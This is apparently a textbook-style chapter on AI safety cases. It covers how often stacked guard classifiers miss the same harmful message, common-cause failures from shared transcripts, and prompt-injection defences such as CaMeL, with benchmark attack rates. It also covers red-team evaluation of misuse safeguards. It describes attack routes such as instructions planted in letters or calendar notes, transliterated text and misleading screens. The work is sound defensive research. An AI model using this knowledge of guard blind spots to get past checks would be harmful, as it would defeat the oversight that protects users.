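Suppose Ruth's developer switches to a main model that takes audio directly and adds a second guard classifier. Both guards check a transcript of each voice message, and either can block it. The developer has measured how often each component fails. But the misuse claim depends on how often a harmful message gets past both guards, which can't be calculated from the separate failure rates alone.

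### Components in series and components that back each other up

Components act in series when the system needs all of them to work. For a guard to catch a spoken request for help with a crime, the transcriber has to write the request down and the guard has to recognise it. Components back each other up when one working component is enough. For example, a harmful message gets through only if both guards miss it.

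For harmless messages, the same two guards are in series, because either can block a message by mistake. If one guard blocks 2% of harmless messages and the other blocks 3%, the assistant blocks between 3% and 5%, depending on how often both guards block the same message.

A guard is a backup only against attacks it can detect. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, illustrate this with invented detection rates. If the main model refuses 60% of direct attacks, an input check catches 70% and an output check catches 50%, then 6% get through (0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5), assuming the layers fail independently. For prompt injection in retrieved documents, which the input check hardly covers, the same three layers let 42% through. Averaging the two figures would be little use, because an attacker will choose the route more likely to succeed.

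### How often two guards miss the same message

The guards have miss rates p₁ and p₂. If they fail independently, the share of harmful messages that both miss is p₁p₂. Otherwise the developer also needs the correlation ρ between their misses, which is 0 when the misses coincide only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always coincide.

To derive the joint miss rate, score each guard 1 for a message it misses and 0 for a message it catches. The product of the two scores is 1 only when both guards miss, so its average is the joint miss rate. Subtracting p₁p₂ from this average gives the covariance of the scores. The correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, and a score of this kind has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). Rearranging gives:

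joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

For miss rates of 0.10 and 0.20, the square root is 0.12.

| Correlation | Joint miss rate | Missed by both, out of 1,000 harmful messages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 20 |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 80 |
| 0.67, the maximum here | 0.10 | 100 |

The correlation cannot reach 1 because one guard misses twice as many messages as the other. When the correlation is at its maximum, the weaker guard misses everything that the better one misses, so it adds no protection. Even at a correlation of 0.5, the weaker guard catches only 20 of the 100 messages that the better guard misses.

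The correlation is often unknown. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for evaluating AI systems, recommends giving a range in that case. For these two guards, the joint miss rate lies between 0 and 0.10, so the safety case can claim no more protection than the better guard provides by itself. Nobody has validated the method as a whole, but this range follows from probability theory alone.

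### Measured overlap between checks

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured the overlap for checks on AI agents' actions, such as deleting a database. The test set contained 560 actions that the checks were supposed to block. One check was a list of 174 text-matching rules, and the other four were general-purpose AI models acting as judges.

| Pair | Separate miss rates | Expected joint rate if independent | Measured joint rate |
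|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and an AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The two judges' misses were correlated at about 0.43, and choosing judges from different companies gave no clear advantage. The rules' misses overlapped much less with the judges' misses, probably because rules and judges work so differently, but Yang did not establish that they were independent. The 1.3% comes from only 7 joint misses, and the true rate could plausibly be from 0.5% to 2.6%. On another team's collection of risky commands, where every check missed most cases, the rules' and judges' misses overlapped more.

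A check's own accuracy was a poor guide to how much it improved the combined system. Extra rules cut the rule list's misses by a fifth, but they caught no action that any group of three judges had missed. A developer choosing a second check should therefore count how many of the first check's misses the second one catches.

The count also depends on whether testers treat a check's referral to a human as a catch. One judge in Yang's study had a miss rate of 1.4% if referrals counted as catches and 9.8% if they didn't. For Ruth's assistant, a warning should count as a catch only if the assistant waits for her answer before acting.

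These results come from a fixed set of actions that nobody adapted to get past the checks. An attacker who knows the rules could write an action that matches none of them.

### When both guards depend on one transcript

The numbers in this example are invented. The transcript loses the harmful content of 5% of harmful messages, so neither guard can detect it. When the content survives, one guard misses 10% of messages and the other misses 20%, independently of each other.

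When the guards are tested from audio input to final verdict, the better one has a miss rate of 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.145, and the weaker one has a miss rate of 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.24. A developer who has only these two miss rates might multiply them.

| Method | Calculation | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the two sound-to-verdict rates | 0.145 × 0.24 | 0.035 |
| Account for the shared transcript | 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02 | 0.069 |
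| Assume nothing about the overlap | The better guard's rate | At most 0.145 |

The correct joint miss rate, 0.069, is about twice the product. Even with perfect guards the rate would be 0.05, because guards cannot detect what the transcript omits. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several protections. The transcript causes 72% of the joint misses, even though the correlation between the two guards' misses is only about 0.23. Halving the transcript's losses would lower the joint rate to 0.045, compared with 0.055 from halving both guards' own miss rates.

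Real transcripts can cause the same problem. *AudioGuard* (2026) notes that transcription errors can remove words that a text guard relies on. The guard became more accurate on speech when its developers also trained it on sentences they had converted to synthetic speech and transcribed back into text. This can help the guard handle garbled wording, but it cannot restore content missing from the transcript.

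Nuclear engineers look systematically for common causes of failure. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes grouping components that are likely to fail for the same reason, usually because they have a similar purpose, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. Ruth's developer could group helper models that use the same transcript, come from the same base model or learned from the same labels. Language is another possible common cause. Darapaneni and colleagues give the example of Telugu written in Latin letters, which could get past both an input check and an output check.

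Components built by separate teams don't necessarily fail independently either. Knight and Leveson tested separately written programs in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) and found that their failures were not independent.

### The ceiling of a cascade

If the lightweight first stage of a cascade catches 95% of harmful items and the stronger second stage catches 98% of those it receives, the cascade catches 0.95 × 0.98, or 93.1%. Improving the second stage cannot raise the total above 95%, because that stage never receives the other 5%. Improving the first stage to 99% would raise the total to 97.0%.

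The 98% must be measured on items that the cheap stage passed to the next stage. If the developer measured it on all harmful items instead, the cascade could catch anywhere from 93% to 95% of them, depending on how much the two stages' misses overlap. The probe in Anthropic's production system likewise limits the share of harmful items that the whole system can catch.

Multiplying published rates can also mislead. The two stages of OpenAI's biology cascade caught 96.0% and 83.8% in separate tests, and multiplying these rates gives 80.4%. But the tests used different sets of conversations, so 80.4% does not describe the cascade's performance on either set.

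A cascade refuses fewer harmless items than two guards that can each block on their own. If the low-compute first stage escalates 10% of harmless items and the stronger second stage blocks 1% of those, the false refusal rate is 0.1%.

### Seven safeguards tested together

The joint-miss formula applies to two checks on the same input, but an attacker can adjust the input to each safeguard or to the whole system. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, separated three quantities that developers can easily confuse:

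- whether the same harmful requests get past two safeguards when the attacker tailors the wording to each
- whether two safeguards fail on exactly the same prompt, as in the formula
- how often an attacker succeeds against the assembled system

They tested seven safeguards: a guard classifier, two probes, two filters for unusual text, an instruction encouraging the model to refuse, and a majority vote over altered copies of the prompt. The safeguards protected Vicuna-7B in the main experiment and Llama-2-7B in a repeat, both small, openly available models from 2023. The attackers pursued 100 harmful requests in three separate runs.

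When the attacker tailored the wording, pairs of safeguards often failed on the same requests, with correlations of up to 0.646. Some requests were easier to get answered whatever the protection, so this overlap does not by itself show a shared weakness. Two runs of the same attack against the model with no safeguard had an average correlation of 0.620, and no pair of safeguards was distinguishable from that level. Accounting for these differences between requests removed 71% of the average correlation among pairs that did not include the guard classifier.

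Two guards can miss the same messages just because those messages are hard to recognise, even if the guards have no design flaw in common. Suppose 900 of 1,000 harmful messages are easy to recognise and 100 are hard, and each guard misses 5% of the easy ones and 55% of the hard ones, or 10% overall. If the guards fail independently within each group, about 33 messages get past both, compared with 10 if every message were equally hard. The developer has to count those 33 misses.

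Two of the safeguards had a correlation of exactly 1 on the same 800 prompts because neither blocked any of them. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore recommend also testing those prompts with no safeguard, to reveal safeguards that do nothing.

The guard classifier looked by far the most useful, cutting the main attack's success rate from 0.74 to 0.03. A second type of attack used only about a thirtieth as many prompts, yet the guard reduced its success rate only from 0.22 to 0.19. A miss rate measured under one type of attack may be a poor guide to the miss rate under another.

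The researchers also compared estimates from separate tests with results for the assembled system on Vicuna-7B.

| Measure | Estimated from separate tests | Measured on the assembled system |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success, all seven safeguards | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Attack success, without the guard classifier | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Harmless requests refused, all seven safeguards | 0.60 | 0.83 |

The estimate of 0.60 is the share of harmless requests that at least one safeguard refused when tested alone. The assembled system refused another 23 of the 100 requests, and no calculation from the separate results could have predicted these extra refusals. Two of the safeguards change the prompt or the instructions to the model, so together they can cause refusals that neither causes alone.

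The study used small, old models. Current main models may refuse more attacks themselves, and newer guards may overlap differently. The study covered only single typed requests, with no images, sound or prompt injection. Its method also works poorly when protection is strong, because there are too few failures to estimate correlations reliably. On Llama-2-7B, the baseline correlation varied from 0.171 to 0.504 between pairs of runs, too widely for a useful comparison. The results show that estimates from separate tests can be too optimistic, but not how large the error would be for Ruth's assistant.

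### How many refusals a guard deserves credit for

When a system refuses a harmful request, the refusal may come from either the guard or the main model. Testers can usually tell which, because a guard's block produces a fixed message and the main model never answers. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, used this to separate the guard's refusals from the main model's in systems with a text guard. They tested the same guard with two openly available main models, using 100 requests per condition.

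| What the guard received | Blocked by the guard | Refused by the main model | Guard's share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A placeholder, with the request in an image | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
| A disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The original request, before the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

An attacker sends only the disguised request, so a deployed guard could never receive the original. Testers can give the guard the original by accident, because one widely used test set stores both versions side by side. The system then appears much safer than it is, with attacks succeeding 1% of the time instead of 25% to 48%.

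A cautious main model can also make an ineffective guard look effective. In a test with 100 requests in images, one main model behind a text guard refused 91, but the guard itself blocked none. With a guard that could process images, the system refused all 100, and the guard blocked 99 of them. With a more compliant main model, Pixtral-12B, attacks succeeded 60% of the time without a guard, 59% and 61% with each of two text guards, and 2% with the image guard. If Ruth's developer relied on the 91 refusals and later changed the main model, the system could lose that protection even though the guard was the same.

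Tests on harmless inputs help explain such results. The text guards blocked none of the 100 harmful images and none of the 200 harmless ones because they never received any of them. Their false refusal rate of zero is therefore not the good sign it would normally be.

A guard's share of refusals doesn't measure how much harm it prevents, because the main model might have refused the same requests anyway. Testers can measure the guard's effect by running identical requests with it on and off. Srivastava gives a hypothetical example in which harm follows 12 of 40 failures without a control and 1 of 80 with it. The observed rate falls by 96%, from 30% to 1.25%, but after allowing for chance in both results, the evidence supports a reduction of only about 59%.

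### Why component tests and whole-system tests are both needed

Component tests let developers try many inputs with few resources and find the source of a fault. They also reveal when a guard is doing nothing, which a whole-system test can miss if the main model is cautious. Whole-system tests cover handovers, fallback paths and interactions between components, such as the extra refusals in the seven-safeguard study. But if no attack gets through, a whole-system test alone doesn't show which protection worked.

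The developer can combine the two kinds of test by sending the same messages through the complete assistant and saving every component's result:

1. Record whether the transcript kept the harmful content, what each guard decided and what the main model answered.
2. Count the messages that both guards missed, instead of estimating the number from separate rates.
3. Give the guards a correct human transcript of the same messages and count again.
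4. Switch off each protection in turn, in a test environment, to measure what it contributes.
5. Repeat the test with harmless messages.
6. Have testers attack the complete assistant and adapt after each failure.

In the invented transcript example, both guards would miss about 69 of 1,000 harmful messages when given machine transcripts and 20 when given correct ones. This difference is a reason for the developer to work on the transcriber before adding a third guard.

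Multiplying component results avoids the very large tests needed to show a very low failure rate, but it requires evidence that the components fail independently. Suppose each of two guards misses nothing in 2,995 tests, which supports a miss rate below 0.1% for each. If the guards fail independently, multiplying these limits suggests a joint miss rate below one in a million, which would take about 3 million harmful messages to test directly. Without evidence of independence, the results support only the 0.1% limit for the pair. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli similarly conclude that experiments cannot justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently at extremely low failure rates.

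### What to report when no test fails

Finding no failures does not mean that the failure rate is zero. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces this warning to a 1983 article on medical statistics by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the upper limit at 95% confidence:

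upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n

| Tests without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 29 | 10% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The tests must resemble real use and be independent of each other. On Llama-2-7B, all seven safeguards together stopped all 300 attempts, which would suggest an upper limit of 1% on the attack success rate. But the attempts were three runs of the same 100 requests, so if the repeats added no new information, the limit would be about 3%. Either figure would apply only to that type of attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed report that they found no successful attack within their search budget, which is more accurate than reporting a success rate of zero.

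When components act in series, the developer can add the upper limits on their failure rates without assuming independence. However, each 95% limit has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so the chance that at least one of two limits is too low could reach 10%. Using 97.5% limits, which are about 3.7 ÷ n after n tests without a failure, keeps that chance to at most 5%. If a transcriber and a guard each pass 1,000 tests without a failure, their limits are 0.37% each, and the combined failure rate is below 0.74% with 95% confidence. The guard's tests must use text like the transcripts it will receive.

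For Ruth's assistant, the record could read: "In tests on build 118, none of 600 harmful voice messages representative of expected use got past both guards. For similar messages, the joint miss rate is below 0.5% with 95% confidence. Separately, testers who knew the design spent 40 hours attacking the complete assistant and found no successful attack." The attack result has no percentage because attackers choose their inputs.

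## Designing the system so that a component failure does little harm

A failure rate measures how often harmful messages get past the guards, but not what happens next. Ruth's developer also has to decide how much harm each failure can do.

### Four choices for a weak component

A developer can remove a weak component, strengthen it, check it against an independent component, or limit what its failure can cause.

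| Choice | When it suits | Money and delay | Accuracy and false refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove it | Users can manage without it, or another component does the same job | Usually saves both | Users lose a function, or the system rejects inputs it used to accept |
| Strengthen it | The fault has a known cause, and someone can change the component | Training and retesting cost money, often with little extra delay in use | Accuracy on ordinary inputs may fall |
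| Check it | Another component makes different mistakes | Two components process every input | Fewer unnoticed errors, but more questions or refusals |
| Limit what its failure can cause | The harm comes from an action that software can block or delay | Design work, sometimes extra model calls, and the user's time | Some legitimate tasks need approval or become impossible |

A developer can remove just part of an input. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) discusses a booking assistant that looks for free times in a calendar. The assistant doesn't need event descriptions, where a stranger could place instructions, so one of the paper's designs withholds them. Ruth's developer could do the same with the notes in calendar invitations, which no guard checks.

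Strengthening a component works best against accidents. Halving the transcriber's error rate roughly halves the number of wrong transcripts, but an attacker looks for the errors that remain. For this reason, Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, calls a 99% detection rate "a failing grade" in application security. Strengthening can still be worthwhile if it takes little effort, as Google's repair of the Gmail router did. Ruth's developer, however, can't retrain the transcriber because it belongs to Supplier B.

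A check lets the assistant ask about some errors that would otherwise go unnoticed. Suppose two text-recognition programs each misread the rent in 10 of 1,000 letters, and in 4 of those letters they make the same mistake. If the assistant asks Ruth whenever the programs disagree, it asks about 12 letters, and 4 errors go unnoticed instead of the 10 it would miss with one program.

Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, survey such checks for cars, drones and robots. They consider simplicity a key feature of a safety monitor because it makes high reliability easier to achieve. They also note that a backup sensor can help with a broken camera but not with a pedestrian detector trained only on people in summer clothes. A check can also be too cautious. A car that stopped for every object its laser detected would be stationary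 much of the time.

Designers can limit the consequences of a component failure without predicting how the component will fail. This approach suits actions such as sending email, because ordinary software can hold an email back regardless of what the main model has read.

### The single-version rule

A system can avoid many version mismatches by transforming each input once and giving the same result to the user preview, the guards and the main model.

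This extends an older security rule, which is to convert an input to a standard form before checking it. The conversion is called canonicalisation, and it is needed because computers can represent the same thing in several ways, such as a file path with or without detours through other folders. MITRE's *CWE-180*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses since 2006, describes programs that check an input before converting it. For example, a program may confirm that a path starts in a permitted folder, then convert the path and open a file somewhere else. Programs should also never decode the same input twice. *IDS01-J*, a coding rule from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, rates checking before converting as a high-severity mistake.

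The conversions in Ruth's assistant are resizing, text recognition and transcription. For a PDF, the developer can turn the pages into images, discard the stored text and run text recognition on those images. The guard and the main model would still receive different versions, because the guard receives only the recognized text while the main model also receives the images. The developer could remove this difference by withholding the images from the main model, but in Cheng's tests models did worse with extracted text than with the image. A guard that accepts images needs more computation but avoids that loss.

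The assistant can enforce the rule in software by computing a hash, a short code that changes if the data changes, for the version each component receives, and stopping if the hashes differ. This check would also catch a fallback path that sends the main model something the guard never received. It can't detect changes that the model provider makes after the data arrives.

The rule prevents disagreement between versions, but the shared transcript can still be wrong. If the transcriber drops a "not", Ruth, the guard and the main model all receive the same wrong sentence, so the rule replaces a version mismatch with a common-cause failure. The developer should therefore keep the original recording and have a second, different transcriber process it. If the two transcripts differ in a date, an amount or a "not", the assistant asks Ruth which is correct. The second transcript never goes to the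 main model, so the guard and the main model still work from the same transcript.

### Separating instructions from outside content

Operating systems can mark a region of memory as a place for data or for runnable instructions, but not both. A language model has no such separation, because it receives a user's request and a stranger's letter in one stream of tokens. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) argues that a similar separation would stop many prompt injections, though probably not all. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats it as an open question whether anyone can build a model that provably keeps the request and the letter apart.

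Developers can instead build the separation around the model. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that once an AI agent has taken in untrusted content, that content must be unable to trigger any consequential action. They describe six patterns, which Ruth's assistant could use as follows:

| Pattern | In Ruth's assistant | What a malicious text could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never receives their results | Almost nothing, but the assistant can't summarise a letter |
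| Plan, then execute | The model fixes the list of actions before it reads any letter | Change the wording of an email that Ruth requested |
| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each letter and can only return "repair", "rent" or "other" | Get its own letter misfiled |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another reads letters but has no tools | Supply a false name, amount or address |
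| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a short program, which calls the reading model where needed | The same, unless further rules prevent it |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the original request before the model writes its answer | Influence whatever the system derived from the request |

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, is the best-known example of the fifth pattern. Willison, who proposed the dual-LLM pattern in 2023, explains how CaMeL improves on it. Suppose Ruth says, "Reply to the tenant's letter and confirm Monday's repair." The planning model receives only this sentence and writes a program that fetches the letter, has the reading model extract the tenant's email address, and sends the reply. With the dual-LLM pattern alone, a malicious letter could still supply an attacker's address.

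CaMeL runs the program in an interpreter that labels every value with its source. The address came from a letter, so the label marks it as untrusted. A policy can then allow emails to Ruth's saved contacts and require her approval for any other address. Neither model has to be retrained, but the developer has to describe in advance what each tool returns, because the planning model writes its program before it sees any results.

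### Measured security and lost usefulness

Researchers usually test such designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks, such as handling email and payments, and 35 attack goals. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports that CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks in its first published evaluation.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) adapted the benchmark to teams of agents, in which a lead agent passes work to specialists. They ran 949 attacked tasks on each of five models. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. Nearly all the improvement came from two older models. GPT-4.1's rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 24.6% to 0.4%. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, but attackers who adapt to a model might do better than the benchmark's attacks.

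CaMeL also lowered the success rate on 112 other professional tasks without attacks, by 21.6 percentage points on average and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues had expected that planning in advance would make an email and calendar assistant only slightly less useful, because strangers' content should rarely determine which actions it takes. That may be true of Ruth's tasks, but the developer needs to measure it.

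Peters-Gill's team used CaMeL without policies on where data may go. Such policies can reduce performance further, as the table shows for tasks without attacks.

| Test | Protection | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Garby and colleagues, banking tasks | CaMeL without policies | 67–71% |
| | CaMeL with policies | 37.5% |
| | Their own agent, Randori, with policies | 65–75% |
| *Formal Policy Enforcement* | AgentDojo's built-in defence | 83.7% |
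| | Policy based on where data came from | 62.5% |
| | Strict information-flow policy | 33.2% |

The banking results come from *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026), and the others from *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026). The strict policy blocks any consequential action once untrusted content is present, so it blocks many ordinary requests.

In Garby's tests, attackers succeeded in 5 of 622 completed runs against CaMeL without policies and in none of 588 with them. Planning in advance therefore provided most of the protection against these attacks. The policies stopped the few attacks that still got through, but they made the system much less useful. They could be more valuable against stronger attacks.

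Randori avoids much of this drawback by letting the planning model approve certain uses of outside data before that model has seen any. It stopped all but 2 of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. If Ruth says "pay the bill in this letter", separating instructions from data can't protect her from a false bill, because she has told the assistant to follow the letter. There were only 16 banking tasks, so small differences between the systems mean little.

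The guarantee also depends on labels staying with data as it passes between agents. In Peters-Gill's tests, every attack that got past CaMeL worked because one agent put outside data into its instruction to another, which then treated the data as its user's request. Sending instructions and data through separate channels stopped all of these attacks but lowered task success by another 3.2 points on average. Garby and colleagues found other gaps in CaMeL's tracking of secrets and built an interpreter with computer-checked proofs to rule them out. If Ruth's developer adds a separate calendar agent, text from letters must keep its untrusted label when it reaches that agent.

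### Least privilege and confirmation

Least privilege means giving a component only the access its job requires. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend that an agent never have more access than its user, and less where possible. For example, Ruth's assistant could be allowed to draft emails but not delete them. If it were hijacked, it then couldn't hide a landlord's warning by deleting it.

Replies need limits too, because an app that automatically loads a picture from a web address can send private data to whoever controls that address. Ruth's inventory listed the reply formatter as irrelevant to both safety claims, but it becomes relevant to the hijacking claim if it ever displays pictures from the web.

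User confirmation is the simplest way to stop a sensitive action, but people who receive too many requests start approving them without reading. Willison quotes the CaMeL paper's own warning about this fatigue. Tallam and Miller propose three levels, which depend on the possible harm:

- Reading information needs no confirmation.
- A change within the user's own files or calendar needs a quick confirmation if it relies on untrusted data.
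- An email, a payment or anything irreversible needs stronger approval.

Suppose Ruth's assistant performs 60 actions a day: 45 lookups, 12 calendar changes and 3 emails. If 4 of the calendar changes use text from strangers, she answers 7 questions a day instead of 60.

The confirmation screen should show the actual recipient, text and attachments rather than the main model's description of them, which an attacker may have influenced. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that even a careful user can miss data hidden in invisible characters, so the email software should remove or flag these characters before showing the email. They also note that reviewing an email is much harder through a voice interface than on a screen.

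Running two models also takes longer than running one. Tallam and Miller estimate that the reading model could take more than 10 seconds to process ten emails, based on response times of 1 to 2 seconds per call. Current models may be faster.

### Does component robustness still matter?

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues believe that careful design may keep a system secure against prompt injection even if its language model is vulnerable. The GPT-4.1 result supports them, since the same model became far harder to hijack, but the robustness of components still matters.

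Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, tested the idea on agents that operate a computer from screenshots. The planning model never sees the screen, so it writes a plan with many branches, and a vision model reports which branch applies. Text that a stranger puts on the screen can't add an action to the plan. But someone who tricks the vision model into misreading the screen can control which planned actions the agent takes, so the plan's safety still depends on that model.

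The team checked the vision model against the web page's underlying code and against a second model. Some attacks got past each check, and even a very cautious setting with many false alarms didn't stop them all. The plan alone used 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent, and adding the second model raised this to 6.57 times. Of the 109 automatically graded tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without protection, the protected system solved 57% within five attempts but only 28% on the first attempt.

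Ruth's assistant has a similar weak point. CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, so if Ruth speaks her requests, the transcriber's output goes straight to the planning model. If the transcriber invented a sentence or picked up a voice from a television in the room, the planning model would treat those words as Ruth's request.

Limiting a system's actions helps even less when the answer itself is harmful. Someone who asks for dangerous instructions doesn't need email or calendar access, so the misuse claim still depends on the guards and the main model. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. If it can only display passages from the official leaflet, it can't invent advice, but a manipulated request could still make it leave out a warning.

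The harm from a misread medical image is harder still to limit. In Clusmann's tests, the models missed cancers even without malicious instructions and missed far more with them, and removing the models' tools would not have helped. A doctor's confirmation helps only if the doctor examines the image properly instead of accepting the model's answer. A hospital could also use the model only to move suspicious scans forward in the queue. A scan with a missed cancer would then stay in the ordinary queue, but it might wait longer as other scans moved ahead, and doctors might look less carefully at scans the model had not flagged. The safety case for such a use still depends heavily on the model's accuracy and robustness.

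### The choices for Ruth's assistant

The table returns to the original design, in which the main model receives transcripts of voice messages.

| Component | Failure | Chosen measure | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo resizing | Small print disappears or hidden text appears | Strengthen it with area averaging, and use one shrunken copy everywhere | Some hidden text survives, and Ruth may not look at the preview |
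| Scanner's text layer | Its text differs from the page | Remove it | Text recognition can still misread the page |
| File router | A file skips the guard | Limit the effect by sending every route through the guard | The wrong handler may extract the wrong text |
| Text recognition | It misreads an amount or a date | Check it with a different program and ask Ruth if they disagree | Both programs make the same mistake |
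| Transcriber | It loses a "not" or invents a request | Check it with a second transcriber, and let voice messages lead only to drafts | Ruth approves a wrong draft or learns of an emergency too late |
| Calendar notes | A stranger's instruction reaches the main model unchecked | Remove them from lookups that need only times | They still reach a model when Ruth asks about them |
| Input guard classifier | It passes a harmful request | Check the reply with the output guard | Both guards miss it, and limits on actions don't help |
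| Main model | It follows a stranger's instruction | Limit the effect by separating planning from reading | False details enter an action that Ruth requested |
| Email and calendar connector | It sends an email without approval | Limit the effect by having the mail server reject new recipients without Ruth's tap | Ruth approves out of habit, or a saved contact receives private data |

The developer can test each row by causing the failure on purpose, for example by replacing a correct transcript with one that asks the assistant to email Ruth's calendar to a stranger. If the assistant does more than prepare a draft, the limit doesn't work, even if the real transcriber would rarely make that mistake.

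## Writing the safety argument and keeping it valid

The developer of Ruth's assistant has a component list, test results and a design that limits harm. A reviewer still needs to know why the results support the misuse and hijacking claims, and whether they will continue to do so after the next software update.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of something, and evidence as an artefact, such as a test record, that establishes facts. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. A defeater is a reason why the claim may be false or the argument may fail.

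Part of the case for voice messages could look like this:

- Claim: a stranger's voice message cannot make the assistant send an email.
- Evidence: the developer replaced 300 correct transcripts with ones that asked for an email, and the assistant sent none.
- Argument: software denies the voice-message route permission to send email, and the test confirms that the block works.
- Defeater: when the transcriber is slow, a fallback path passes the recording to a part of the system that can send email.

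Without the argument, 300 tests would only support a claim that the failure rate is below about 1% for similar transcripts. The block gives a reason to expect the same result for untested transcripts. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises a published template for AI safety cases because the template puts evidence directly under a claim, with no argument connecting them.

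A developer can answer a defeater by showing that it is false, changing the system or narrowing the claim. Any remaining doubt belongs in the safety case, along with the name of the person who accepted it.

Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking safety cases, includes a systematic search for defeaters. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, 2025) applied it to an argument that an AI system cannot help with serious cyberattacks. They recommend using outside challengers whose explicit goal is to find flaws, because developers have blind spots about their own systems.

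They decide which defeater to investigate first by considering how likely it is to be true, how much it would reduce confidence, whether it would break the argument's logic, and how much work it would take to resolve. The fallback path in the example should come early because it would defeat the claim outright and a tester can look for it by switching off the transcriber.

### An example safety case for misuse safeguards

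*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a full argument for a hypothetical AI assistant. Without safeguards, this assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm, so its developer cannot argue that it lacks the ability. The top claim is that, with safeguards, the assistant adds no more than a threshold amount, T, to the expected harm.

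The developer gathers the evidence in four steps:

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the route to harm.
2. A red team, a group of people with an incentive to get past the safeguards, tries to get the requests answered. Each answer receives a score from 0 for no help to 1 for as much help as the unguarded model gives.
3. The developer plots how many requests each member gets answered against the time spent.
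4. An uplift model converts this time into an estimate of added harm.

The developer can test some safeguards separately. For example, the developer doesn't ban red-team accounts during the main test, because bans would interrupt the search for weaknesses. Whenever an account would have been banned, the developer adds a time penalty, and another team measures how long a banned user would need to get back in.

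The uplift model calculates:

expected harm per year = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

*a* is the number of attempts per year, and *D* is the damage from a successful one. The function *p(t)* gives the chance of success after time *t*, and *f(t)* describes how much time people are willing to spend, so the integral is the average chance of success. The developer calculates uplift as the expected harm with the guarded assistant minus the expected harm without any assistant.

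Safeguards reduce harm in this model by making attempts take longer. If a novice needs *r* answers and an unguarded assistant would supply *Q* a day, the work takes *r ÷ Q* days. Safeguards add *E(r)*, the time needed to get past them. With invented figures, 20 answers at 5 a day take 4 days, and 30 days spent getting past the safeguards raises the total to 34, by which time many people would have given up.

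The next table also uses invented figures, with 10 attempts a year and £100 million of damage per success.

| Situation | Average chance of success | Expected harm per year | Added by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.10% | £1.0 million | – |
| Assistant without safeguards | 1.00% | £10.0 million | £9.0 million |
| Assistant with safeguards, as tested | 0.15% | £1.5 million | £0.5 million |

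If T is £1 million a year, the guarded assistant passes. The developer then keeps testing after release and promises to correct any dangerous change within one month, by restricting access if necessary. In a simulation by Clymer and colleagues, all safeguards suddenly stopped working, and the risk took three months to exceed the threshold. One month was therefore fast enough, but only for the example's parameters and for a kind of harm that takes weeks or months to prepare. The researchers leave faster harms as an open problem.

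Clymer and colleagues call the uplift model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. A red team can measure how long it takes to get past the safeguards, but experts have to estimate the number of attempts and the damage. The result is proportional to both estimates, so a tenfold error in either makes the result wrong by a factor of ten.

### How an untested image or audio path breaks the case

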